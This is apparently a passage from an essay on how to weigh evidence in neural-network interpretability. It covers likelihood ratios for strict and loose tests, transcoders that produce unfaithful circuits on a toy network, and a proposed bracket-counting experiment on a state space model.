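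Passing a test is stronger evidence when wrong explanations rarely pass it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a correct explanation of one network passes a strict test 80% of the time and a wrong one passes 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability that the explanation is correct from 0.5 to 0.94. Now suppose a method passes a loose test on a new architecture 90% of the time if it finds learned structure and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Passes on ten architectures have a combined ratio of (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, which raises the probability that the method finds learned structure from 0.5 to only 0.76. Even 0.76 is too high, because the calculation treats the passes as independent, although the same method produced them all.

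A strict test can refute an explanation that looks convincing, as Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender did for many small, readable circuits. One well-chosen network can also refute the claim that a widely used tool is reliable. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits in language models, on a toy network whose mechanism was already known. The transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. Success on any number of large models would not have revealed this, because nobody knows those models' mechanisms.

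A strict test in a single network can't rule out that the result is a by-product of that network's architecture. The proofs about finding the largest number are as rigorous as any result in interpretability, but even repeated on 151 random seeds, they don't show whether a network without attention would solve the task in a similar way.

Building a method for one architecture also doesn't guarantee precision. Unlike the proofs, the search for sparse circuits has no safeguard against succeeding on untrained networks. Drori cites earlier work in which similar searches found parts of randomly weighted vision networks that did well on real tasks.

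The two kinds of evidence strengthen each other when researchers can use a precise account of one network to predict something otherwise surprising about another. Gao and colleagues came close to this when they tested dense transformers of similar ability on long nested lists and found the same mistake. However, the dense models had much the same architecture, and long lists may be harder for any model.

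A stricter version would test the bracket account on a state space model. If the model averages over the preceding tokens, placing harmless text before a short nested list should also make the list look flat to the model. If it keeps a running count of open brackets, the extra text should make little difference. A researcher could then change the average or the count directly and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If the state space model also averages, this would be good evidence that averaging is not just a by-product of attention. If it counts, the account of the transformer would still hold, but as a finding about one architecture.
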